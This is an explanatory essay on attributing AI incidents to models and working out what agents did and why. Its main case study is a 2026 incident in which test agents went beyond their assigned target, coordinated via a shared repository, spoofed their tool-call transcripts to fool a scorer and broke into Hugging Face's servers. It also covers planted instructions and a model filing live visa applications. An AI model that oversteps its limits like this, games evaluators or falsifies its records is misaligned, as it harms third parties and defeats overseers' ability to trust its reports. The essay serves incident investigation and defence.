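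Suppose a text begins "The sun", and model A gives the next token a probability of 0.40 for "is", 0.25 for "was", 0.20 for "also", 0.10 for "shines" and 0.03 for "beautiful". The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so "is" has a surprise of 0.9 and "beautiful" has a surprise of 3.5. If A writes the text, the surprise at this point averages about 1.4. Another writer might choose "beautiful" more often than A would, which raises the average, or always choose "is", which lowers it.

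The test compares two averages over the N tokens of the text:

l = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ)

h = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

Here p(yₙ) is A's probability for the token that actually appears at position n, given everything before it. The inner sum in h runs over every token that could have appeared there. l is the surprise of the actual text, and h is the surprise to expect if A had generated the tokens. If the difference between l and h is at most a threshold t, the investigators attribute the text to A.

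A higher t means fewer misses but more false attributions, and a longer text reduces both. Radvand and colleagues prove that, for any practical t, the chance of missing a text that A did write is at most

2 exp[−N t² / (8.16 log K)²]

where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Because t is squared, halving it requires four times as much text for the same guarantee. The chance of a false attribution also falls exponentially with length, as long as the real writer's text differs from A's by some minimum amount on this measure and t is less than half that amount. Without such an assumption there could be no guarantee, since no test can separate two sources with identical probabilities.

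The formula guarantees a low miss rate only for very long texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% takes about 187,000 tokens at t = 0.5 and about 750,000 at t = 0.25. A forty-line script might have 400 tokens. Radvand and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative, and for short texts the experiments are a better guide.

Radvand and colleagues gave four models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen) the first 30 tokens of news articles and Wikipedia passages, and had each model write 300 tokens. Because the candidates were all known, the test could pick the model under which the text was most probable. It wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to any given model. It missed 14% of Llama 3's news articles and 10% of its Wikipedia passages, but never more than 4% for the other models. The researchers expl ​ain Llama 3's higher miss rates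 by its similarity to Llama 2.

Another experiment used a version of the threshold test to separate a model's text from human text. With false attributions held to 1%, the test identified between 72% and 100% of the model's texts, depending on the model and the subject. In tests of lengths up to 150 tokens, news and stories mostly needed only 20 to 30 tokens to get close to the 150-token result, while factual text needed 50 to 100. This is encouraging for short scripts, although the experiment didn't include any code. It also didn't measure how often the test would attribute an unfamiliar model's work to A, because all the texts that A hadn't written came from humans.

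When there are two known candidates, A and B, the same probabilities give an LR directly:

LR = exp[N (l_B − l_A)]

If a 200-token script has an average surprise of 1.20 nats per token under model A and 1.25 under model B, the likelihood ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in favor of A. Small errors in the per-token values add up in the same way. An agent's prompt may include long instructions and several files, and if nobody saved them, investigators will calculate the wrong probabilities for both models. They should compare any such ratio with the ratios for scripts whose authorship they know.

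Another obstacle is that some companies, including Anthropic, don't provide token probabilities, so an outsider has to estimate them by running the model repeatedly. Radvand and colleagues found that about 1,000 samples at each position usually worked nearly as well as exact probabilities. Editing the text also makes detection harder. When the researchers used a stand-in model to separate AI text from human text, replacing words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 82.5% to 48.6%, with false positives held to 5%.

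### Classifiers trained on style

A classifier needs many sample texts from each candidate model, but not the suspected model's probabilities. It learns how the candidates' texts differ and gives each candidate a score. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's with 97.56% accuracy. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), Mikros notes that their benchmark contains 32,000 programs and that the two models are closely related, which makes the result impressive.

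If the errors are equally common in both directions, the likelihood ratio (LR) for GPT-4.1 over GPT-4o is 0.9756 / 0.0244 = 40 when the classifier picks GPT-4.1. But a classifier with two options will assign every program to one of them, including programs that neither model wrote. Suppose it assigns 60% of some third model's programs to GPT-4.1. The LR for GPT-4.1 over that model is then 0.9756 / 0.60, or about 1.6. The classifier's accuracy can't be used to estimate this 60%, because the test didn't include the third model's programs.

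Other studies have the same limitation. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) covers four models and four programming languages. *kNNProxy* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 84% among four long-outdated models. Most of the errors were between Claude and either Llama 2 or PaLM 2.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) examines how much identifying information remains as the candidate models become more similar and as someone shortens, reformats or paraphrases the text. It cites earlier benchmarks in which detectors did worse on models they hadn't seen. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), Ko, Lee and colleagues propose ATLAS, which learns how probable a text is under each family of models and compares those probabilities. They designed it for unfamiliar subjects and later versions of a family. Comparing probabilities is closer to what a likelihood ratio requires, but the correct family still has to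 be among those compared.

### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

Suppose a classifier scores scripts from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble the work of the developer's model, and it gives the deletion script 0.84. The investigators have that model write 100 scripts for similar tasks, and they collect 1,000 scripts from other models. Scores fall between 0.8 and 0.9 for 30 of the 100 and 6 of the 1,000, so the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.006 = 50. The investigators count only scores near 0.84, not every score above a threshold, because a script that scored 0.99 would be stronger evidence.

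These collections are about the right size. *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2023) suggests roughly 100 same-source scores and 1,000 different-source scores to support LRs between 1/100 and 1,000. When the alternative is true, an LR above 1,000 should occur at most once in 1,000 comparisons, so we can't tell from a smaller collection how rare such a score is.

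Some forensic scientists object to scores that measure only similarity, because they give common and rare features the same weight. Two scripts may resemble each other because both use boilerplate that every model writes. Vergeer proves that a well-calibrated score still leads to decisions at least as good, on average, as those made without the evidence. Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024) reach the same conclusion more simply in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, but point out that a decision in a particular case can still get worse.

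An average may not reassure a developer facing a lawsuit. One remedy is anchoring, which means working out how often other sources would score this high against the particular model. If that model writes very typical scripts, many other sources will score this high, and the likelihood ratio (LR) will be lower.

### Specific-source and common-source propositions

"The developer's model wrote the script" is a specific-source proposition, because it names the source. If a second firm loses its invoices to a similar script in the same week, and nobody knows which model wrote either script, the investigators can still ask whether the same model wrote both or two different models did. These are common-source propositions. A high LR would link the two incidents without identifying the model.

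The two kinds of question also use different data. For the specific-source question, investigators ideally collect many samples from the named source. For the common-source question, they collect pairs of scripts from many models, some from the same model and some from different ones. Some statisticians argue that common-source LRs are irrelevant once there is a known suspect. Vergeer disagrees and shows that they usually still help, though specific-source LRs do at least as well on average. Boonstra and colleagues argue that both kinds of LR address the same question with different amounts of information.

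Vergeer's main reason for using common-source data is that he considers it extremely challenging, for most kinds of forensic evidence, to produce 100 new comparisons from the specific source in every case. Producing them with an AI model may take minutes. AI investigators should therefore normally use specific-source data while they can still run the right version, and use pairs from other models if the developer has retired that version.

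### Choosing the alternative population

The LR of 50 compared the developer's model with other companies' models. Other possible authors might produce similar scripts much more often:

| Alternative author of the script | Share of its scripts scoring 0.8 to 0.9 | LR |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's independently trained model | 0.6% | 50 |
| A model trained on the developer's model's outputs | 10% | 3 |
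| A person who heavily edited the developer's model's draft | 15% | 2 |
| A fine-tuned variant of the developer's model | 20% | 1.5 |

(Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples.) If several alternatives are plausible, the investigators can average the percentages, weighted by how likely each alternative is if the developer's model didn't write the script. Suppose they give 90% of the weight to independent models and 5% each to fine-tuned variants and to models trained on the developer's model's outputs. The average is

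0.90 × 0.006 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0204

and the LR falls from 50 to about 15. Two alternatives with a tenth of the weight between them account for most of the drop. The weights come from the circumstances, such as whether the developer has released the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it, so the investigators should report them separately from the classifier's results.

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Ko and colleagues suggest that ATLAS can help identify which model another was distilled from by measuring which model it most resembles. This resemblance also makes it harder to attribute a single script to the original model.

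The possibility that a human edited the script needs more careful wording, because the model did write part of it. It may be better to ask separately who wrote the lines that deleted the files.

The population also has to suit the case. If the alternative is that a person wrote the text unaided, it matters a great deal which people are in the population. Radvand and colleagues cite a study in which AI detectors flagged 48% to 76% of essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written. If the alternative author is such a writer, a flag gives an LR for machine authorship of at most about 2, however good the detector is on other people's prose. Mikros reports that methods for identifying the source model also do worse when applied across language families and writing systems. For the invoice case, investigators should collect scripts that do similar jobs in the same programming language,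 from models that the vendor or the firm could plausibly have been using.

### Theoretical and computing limits

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) argues that attribution can be impossible even with unlimited output. It uses a framework that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published in 1967. An algorithm receives texts one at a time from an unknown source and must settle on the right source after finitely many steps. Every text that the source can produce eventually appears.

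Deciding whether a given model produced the output is possible with a finite list of candidate models if they differ in which texts they can produce at all. It can be impossible with an infinite list, whether or not the candidates assign probabilities to their texts. Cebrian and colleagues prove that it can be impossible even with two candidates, if both can produce the same texts with different probabilities.

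In their example, two models write only strings of the letter x. The first writes "x" with probability 3/8 and "xx" with probability 3/8, while the second writes them with probabilities 5/8 and 1/8. Longer strings follow a similar pattern. Gold's framework lets an adversary present the strings in any order, such as shortest first, so how often each string appears can't help tell the two models apart.

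But investigators normally see outputs about as often as the model produces them, and then the two models are easy to tell apart. Each string of odd length has an LR of 0.6 for the first model over the second, and each string of even length has an LR of 3. The first model produces odd and even lengths equally often, so twenty typical outputs from it, ten of each, have a combined LR of (0.6 × 3)¹⁰, or about 357. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would reveal the difference. For incidents, the proof matters mainly when somebody else chooses which outputs the investigators see.

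The argument about infinite lists depends on fine-tuning, since someone could in principle train a model to produce exactly the texts in any finite set. A developer could say this about any script. It's another explanation made to fit the findings, and it deserves a very low prior without some sign that anyone was imitating the developer's model.

Cebrian and colleagues also count candidate models, using data that included 359 language models and 112 datasets as of January 2025. If each open model can be fine-tuned on at most one dataset, there are more than 30,000 possible variants, and the number doubles about every six months. Allowing combinations of up to three datasets gives around 10 million, doubling about every 3.4 months. Most of these variants don't exist, and an investigator can rule out many of those that do because nobody involved had access to them.

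Computing time isn't much of an obstacle for a single incident. Cebrian and colleagues optimistically estimate that Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, could check a text of 100,000 tokens against every known model in about 1.3 seconds. Their figure of 200 years is for checking everything that US adults generate in a year. An investigator with one script is more likely to be stuck because companies won't let outsiders run their models or see the probabilities. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that developers should build in traceability beforehand, through usage logs and signatures. That seems right, though their impossibility results matter less for most incidents than they suggest.

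### Which copy, which account and which instructions

Even if the investigators are almost certain that the developer's model wrote the deletion script, only the records can show which copy of the model wrote it. A log entry may also include the account, but the vendor might serve forty clients through one account, and a thief's requests made with the vendor's access key would look like the vendor's. The investigators would need the vendor's records to trace the request to the accounting firm.

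Investigators also need the input. The model might have written the same script because a partner asked it to clear out a folder, because it read a planted instruction, or because an employee asked for an example of how to delete files. If the developer stored only outputs, the investigators can't tell from its log which of these happened. If the input already contains the script, the model only repeated it, and the investigators have to find out who put it there.

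## Establishing what the system did and on whose instructions

Suppose the investigators are satisfied that the developer's model wrote the deletion script, and that the server's log and the assistant's log of its tool calls agree that the assistant ran it. The accounting firm then knows what the assistant did, but not whether it was following anyone's instructions. Five accounts are worth considering in almost any AI incident:

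| Account | What investigators should find if it is true | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A user told the assistant to do it | A request that covers the deletion, sent before it happened | Prompts, chat messages, system prompt |
| An outsider planted an instruction | Text asking for the deletion in something the assistant read beforehand | The model's full input, including files and web pages |
| The assistant did its task in a badly configured environment | A command that would have harmed nobody in the environment the operators thought they had | Configuration files, permissions |
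| Other agents drew the assistant in | Messages from other agents before the assistant changed course | Agents' messages, shared files, network logs |
| The assistant went beyond its task unprompted | Nothing in the input that asks for the deletion, and a plan that first appears in the assistant's own text | The full transcript, replays |

The last account, that the assistant acted unprompted, is the hardest to support because much of the evidence for it is the absence of an instruction. Suppose investigators search everything the assistant read that night and find no text asking it to delete anything. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that such a search would miss a planted instruction 5% of the time and would find nothing 99% of the time if nobody had planted one. The likelihood ratio for the unprompted account over the planted instruction is then 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20. But if the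 firm kept only what its staff typed and what the assistant replied, the search would find nothing on either account, and the ratio would be about 1. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns smaller organisations about this gap, and its list of logs to collect includes the sources a system retrieved and changes to its plugins, as well as prompts and tool calls.

A planted instruction may not have caused the deletion. The assistant may have read it afterward, or read it and ignored it. Investigators can test this by rerunning the model with and without the instruction. If it deletes the invoices in 80 of 100 runs with the instruction and 2 of 100 without it, the instruction makes deletion much more likely.

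A system can be badly configured while any of the other accounts is also true, as with the weak checks in the financial assistant case. Bad configuration competes with those accounts only when it could explain the harm by itself, for example if the operators had mistakenly connected the assistant to the live server instead of a copy.

Voluntary US government guidance now distinguishes between instructed and uninstructed conduct. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. An agent therefore counts as instructed if it obeys a planted instruction or if someone trained it to misbehave on a signal. An agent that exploits an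 accidental misconfiguration can still count as uninstructed.

The definition doesn't mention requests from other agents. Such requests usually come from neither the operator nor an adversary, so read literally, the definition treats an agent carrying out its peers' orders as acting without instructions. That may be a sensible way to classify incidents, but an investigator should still record who asked for what, because this matters a good deal in the largest incident of 2026.

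### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

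Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited through the specified weakness, though nobody had intended this. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some of them noticed traces of other agents in a software repository that they all used, and on the evening of July 8 one agent began leaving messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages.

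The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have passed by simply submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not include.

As part of that effort, the agents searched for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. At about 01:30 UTC on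 July 12, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model" and never meant to release. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. For the test, OpenAI had turned off Sol's cyber classifiers, which are safeguards against hacking.

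### Whose instructions were the agents following?

OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, but its prompts told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues ran classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts and saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Even with 30 transcripts, finding no such case is compatible with up to about a tenth of the agents having misunderstood. Still, together with the wording of the prompts, this finding makes the first account unlikely for most of them.

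The environment contributed. Fewer agents would have had a reason to cheat if the tasks had not been impossible, and they might never have found each other without the shared repository. But neither the tasks nor the repository explains why an agent went ahead with an attack it had recognised as out of scope.

The remaining accounts are that other agents prompted the conduct or that it was unprompted, and which one fits depends on the agent. The agent that started the main message board can't have joined because of messages on it. It had decided that its task was impossible, noticed that it shared the repository with other agents, and asked them for ideas. A smaller board had existed for a few hours, but this agent didn't know about it. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials had taken up a search that the main board's founder had suggested there.

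For the agents that joined later, the investigators had a model tag the reasons that 100 of them gave for joining during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
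| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. Most of these agents seem to have been using an opportunity the board gave them rather than obeying an order. The same model tagged understanding the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%, so the investigators concluded that the attack was mostly about understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. They also said that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they hadn't inspected the tags in detail. The tags rest on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal their real aims.

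One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that training taught them to treat a peer's request as part of the job, it is harder to tell from the prompts alone whether they were following instructions or going beyond them. The investigation's scope did not include how the training had shaped the agents.

### When the records may be false

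Much of this reconstruction depends on transcripts, which the agents were trying to falsify so that the scorer would think they had obtained their flags legitimately. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators had showed a clear interest in tampering, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contain false entries. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The most advanced technique let an agent appear to run one command while running another.

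All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The preparations also appeared in the transcripts, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing existing entries. But they couldn't rule out subtler falsification, which would be harder to detect.

An agent can choose when to falsify its transcript, so investigators should trust entries at critical moments less than the average entry. Suppose someone copied a Hugging Face database at 08:40, and a suspected agent's transcript shows it running a harmless command at that moment. The 7% figure doesn't give the chance that this entry is false, since a transcript with one false entry may contain thousands of true ones. If the agent did copy the database, say there is a 2% chance that it would have faked a harmless command just then. If it didn't, a harmless entry is almost certain. The LR is 1 / 0.02 = 50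 in the agent's favour, and more detail in the entry can't raise it much.

A log that the agent couldn't reach can raise it. Suppose a network gateway recorded no traffic from that agent to Hugging Face at 08:40, and such a gateway would miss a real transfer 1% of the time. If the gateway's errors have nothing to do with the agent's fakery, the combined LR is about 5,000. (These figures are made up too.)

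Any agent could post to the message board under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically, but only 429 of the roughly 63,000 messages in the period were signed. A name on a message was therefore weak evidence of who sent it, so Wijk and colleagues looked for the point in a transcript where an agent wrote the message. Who wrote a message is a source-level question, and answering it is part of answering the activity-level question of what an agent did.

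The investigators also had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts recorded only the rough start and end times of each run. An error of a few minutes could reverse the apparent order in which two agents discovered something, and lead the investigators to the wrong conclusion about which had learned from the other.

### When the records are incomplete

OpenAI initially planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They began with about 80 transcripts, which OpenAI later increased to about 285. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion, and they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After two more visits, which brought their time there to six days, the investigators had a much fuller set, including 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected with a simple search for use of the board.

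The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. After two days, they also still thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was a stage in some large project. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that coordinated much of the others' work.

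The investigators tested the final set by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each to its author. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the probable author of another six. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the true miss rate could still be almost 5%, so this is about the strongest claim a sample of that size can support. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that their records covered a bit over 90% of the activity. This kind of test takes little work, and other investigators should copy it whenever a company selects the records.

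The investigators couldn't run the internal model that accounted for most of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So they couldn't put the model back in the same situation with something changed, such as removing the message board, and see what it did.

### An analyst that had taken part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and nobody could have read them in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked as far as they could.

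They reported that Sol made errors they didn't notice for some time. It often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable, and it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

These weaknesses cast little doubt on the false tool calls, because a person can see the wrong output in the transcript. They cast more doubt on findings that a behaviour was rare or absent. Sol reported that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, but an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool calls. If such a search overlooks a rare behaviour half the time, it is only twice as likely to find nothing when the behaviour is absent as when it is present.

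Investigators of large incidents will probably have to use AI to review transcripts. They could at least give the same transcripts to models from different developers, plant some known examples to see how many each model finds, and have people read a random sample in full.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI defined the period under investigation and supplied all the main records. It could redact anything that wasn't public, and it commented on drafts. The investigators agreed to a list of seven questions that left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern. The scope excluded the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May, and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 direct quotations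 from the agents' reasoning, while a private version had more than 100.

Other critics object to the choice of investigator. They complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity or incident-response firms (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

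The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, although they used roughly $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis. According to the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

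The critics seem right that this investigation lacked the independence of an accident investigation with legal powers. But a commercial firm may not have been more independent, since OpenAI would have been paying it. Such a firm would probably have been better at establishing how much of Hugging Face's network the agents reached, but the questions here were mostly about what the agents were doing and why, which METR and Redwood specialise in.

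The findings that depend on OpenAI's word, such as how it trained the internal model, are the most open to doubt. The findings that damage OpenAI are easier to believe, because it had no reason to want them in the report. Hugging Face's server logs would have been a useful check on the rest, because they didn't come from OpenAI.

### One agent, the group, or the influence between them

With 700 agents involved, "the system attacked Hugging Face" can mean several things, and each needs its own alternative:

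| Subject | Proposition | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers did so on its own initiative | Another agent had assigned it the job |
| The group | The break-in took the combined work of many agents | One agent would have managed it alone |
| Influence | Reading the board led this agent to join the attack | This agent would have attacked Hugging Face anyway |

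In its transcript, the single agent wrote that it might find records of earlier attempts at its task, and that it had a large budget left and could help the others. This suggests it acted on its own initiative, though an agent with an assignment might have written much the same.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group of agents reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One reason is that some agents took risks that couldn't benefit them. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never learn how the answer was scored. Agents used the board to arrange for the others to get information about the scorer after their own runs had ended. Another agent volunteered for an experiment that seems to have ended its run permanently, and the others warned each other not to repeat it.

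It's harder to say whether any one agent was essential. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the one whose method caught on, and two agents separately came up with personal mailboxes. This suggests removing one inventor would often have changed little. If so, ρ, the measure of interchangeability that Sardianos and colleagues propose, would be close to 1. Coordinators may have been harder to replace. One sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it, but nobody has rerun the events without it to test whether it was essential.

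Showing that the board influenced agents requires a comparison with agents that didn't use it. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part, but they were mostly copies of one model doing similar tasks and might have behaved alike without any contact. The investigators analyzed only agents that used the board. Tens of thousands of others ran at around the same time, and their transcripts could show how often agents that never found the board attacked Hugging Face. If 30% of comparable agents had done so, about a third of those that joined through the board would probably have attacked anyway. The real figure could be far lower, partly because the board supplied credentials and methods as well as encouragement. Rerunning an agent with the credentials but without the messages could help separate these effects.

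Agents also sometimes restrained each other. One agent with access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The transcripts record both the request and the change of plan, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a coincidence in timing would be.

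An experiment could supply the comparison that the Hugging Face records lack. Researchers could give many agents the same test, let a randomly chosen half see a teammate cheat and get away with it, and count how many in each half cheat. A third group could see the teammate's cheat fail, which would show whether the cheat's success matters.

Suppose 40% of the agents that saw the successful cheat go on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw nothing (both figures are invented). Because the agents that saw it were chosen at random, about 90% of the cheating in that group wouldn't have happened if they hadn't seen it (1 − 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.90).

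An investigator couldn't assume the 90% rate applied to the Hugging Face incident. Many of the agents there were already looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so their starting rate was probably well above 4%. Cheating on a test is also a smaller step than attacking another company. But where agents could see each other's work, such a result would make it more likely, before looking at the other evidence, that they had influenced each other. Even without such a result, investigators should find out what each agent had seen before it misbehaved.

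### A practice form and a live website

Sometimes the main uncertainty is where an agent was working, not who was talking to it. In another incident, an Anthropic model given a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. It is easy to establish that the model was told to fill in a form, but it matters more whether its operators connected it to the live site by mistake or gave it a practice page and it went to the live site itself.

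The configuration file and the network log should help investigators tell these accounts apart. If the operators caused the incident by mistake, the configuration should contain the live site's address, and the log should show the model going there first. If the model went to the live site on its own, the log should show it opening the practice page and then moving on, perhaps after a search or an error. In that case, investigators would also check the model's input for anything that might have sent it to the live site.

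The number of applications adds little evidence, because one wrong address could produce all twenty. An investigator who multiplied twenty likelihood ratios together, one for each application, would be counting the same evidence twenty times. The investigator also cannot tell from the configuration or the network log whether the model realised that the site was real. That question belongs to the intent level.

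### Records to preserve

Most of these difficulties are easier to prevent than to repair. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten practices, one of which is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Several of the others would also help an investigator. The agencies advise operators to state a task's scope and limits clearly in the agent's instructions, which makes it easier to tell later whether the agent exceeded them. They also advise limiting communication between agents to intended channels and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. The gateway's log is valuable because it is kept outside the agent's machine.

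Earlier guidance is more specific about what to monitor. In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with the NSA, ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TechInformed, the guidance tells operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log changes in identity and privileges. It also recommends several independent monitoring systems, so that operators can check agents' reports against system logs.

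Official advice on evidence is still developing. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.) In the meantime, an organisation that runs agents could reasonably keep the following:

- The full input to the model at each step, including the system prompt, files, web pages and messages from other agents. Without it, nobody can distinguish a planted instruction from unprompted conduct.
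- Every tool call and its result, with the time, in a log that the agent can't alter. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could edit some logs inside their own environment, but the investigators used transcripts that a separate system had recorded.
- Network logs from outside the agent's environment.
- The configuration as it stood during the incident, including permissions, website addresses and scheduled jobs. Operators tend to fix these first, and may destroy the evidence by doing so.
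- A copy of any place where agents could leave something for each other, even if nobody intended it as a means of communication. On July 6, two days before the main board began, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software repository for security reasons, which erased the messages that earlier agents had left there.
- Transcripts from similar agents that did nothing wrong, since influence can't be estimated from the participants alone.
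- The exact version of the model, in a form that investigators can run.

This is a lot of data, and some of it will contain customers' private information. An operator that can't keep everything for long could set a short retention period and suspend deletion as soon as someone reports an incident. The model itself should be the easiest to keep, since its weights don't grow with use and one copy covers every incident involving that version.

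## Defining deliberate action so that it can be tested

Suppose the records in the invoice case establish that the assistant ran the script, and that nobody had told it to delete invoices or planted an instruction. A partner at the accounting firm asks whether the assistant meant to delete them. Two investigators who agree about every line of the transcript could still give her different answers. One might say yes because the assistant had worked out that these were the only copies, while the other might say no because it was only trying to free disk space. Their answers differ because "meant to", like "the AI went rogue", covers several claims, and each investigator is judging a different one.

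It helps to split the question into five propositions, each with its own alternative:

| Component | Proposition | Alternative | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The assistant represented the loss of the invoices as a result of running the script | It took the files for duplicates | Earlier searches for a backup, and what they returned |
| Purpose | It ran the script to get rid of the invoices, or for something that required this | It ran the script to free disk space, and the loss was a side effect | Whether it still deletes them when the disk has plenty of space |
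| Reality | It took the server to be the firm's live server | It took the server to be a test copy | Whether it behaves differently when it has good evidence either way |
| Permission | It took the deletion to be outside what it was allowed to do | It read "tidy up the server" as covering the deletion | Attempts to get around a confirmation step |
| Concealment | It worded its report to the firm so as to hide the deletion | It left the deletion out because its reports never list deleted files | Its reports on harmless deletions |

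"Represented" and "took" here mean that the assistant had the information in some form that could affect what it did. They don't imply that it was conscious of anything. A sentence in its reasoning trace about missing backups would be evidence that it had the information, but it could also have the information without writing it down.

The answers can differ, because the assistant may have foreseen the loss without aiming at it, or known that it lacked permission while believing that the server was a test copy. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. This is good evidence of what the agent believed about its permission, but little evidence of what it was trying to achieve. The components aren't independent, because an agent can't aim at a result it never represented, and it has more reason to hide an act it believed was forbidden.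 An investigator therefore can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

The alternatives in the table are dull and easy to overlook. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint about research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimp signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they didn't work out how often such pairs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his team's sessions with another chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

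Two of their AI examples are directly relevant to the table. In one study, researchers called it spontaneous deception when a model didn't tell an auditor about a request they considered unethical, but the model may not have classed the request as unethical. In another, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real conversations, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. But classifying transcripts of other conversations is a different task from recognising one's own situation, so this is weak evidence about what an agent took its own target to be.

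### The counterfactual test

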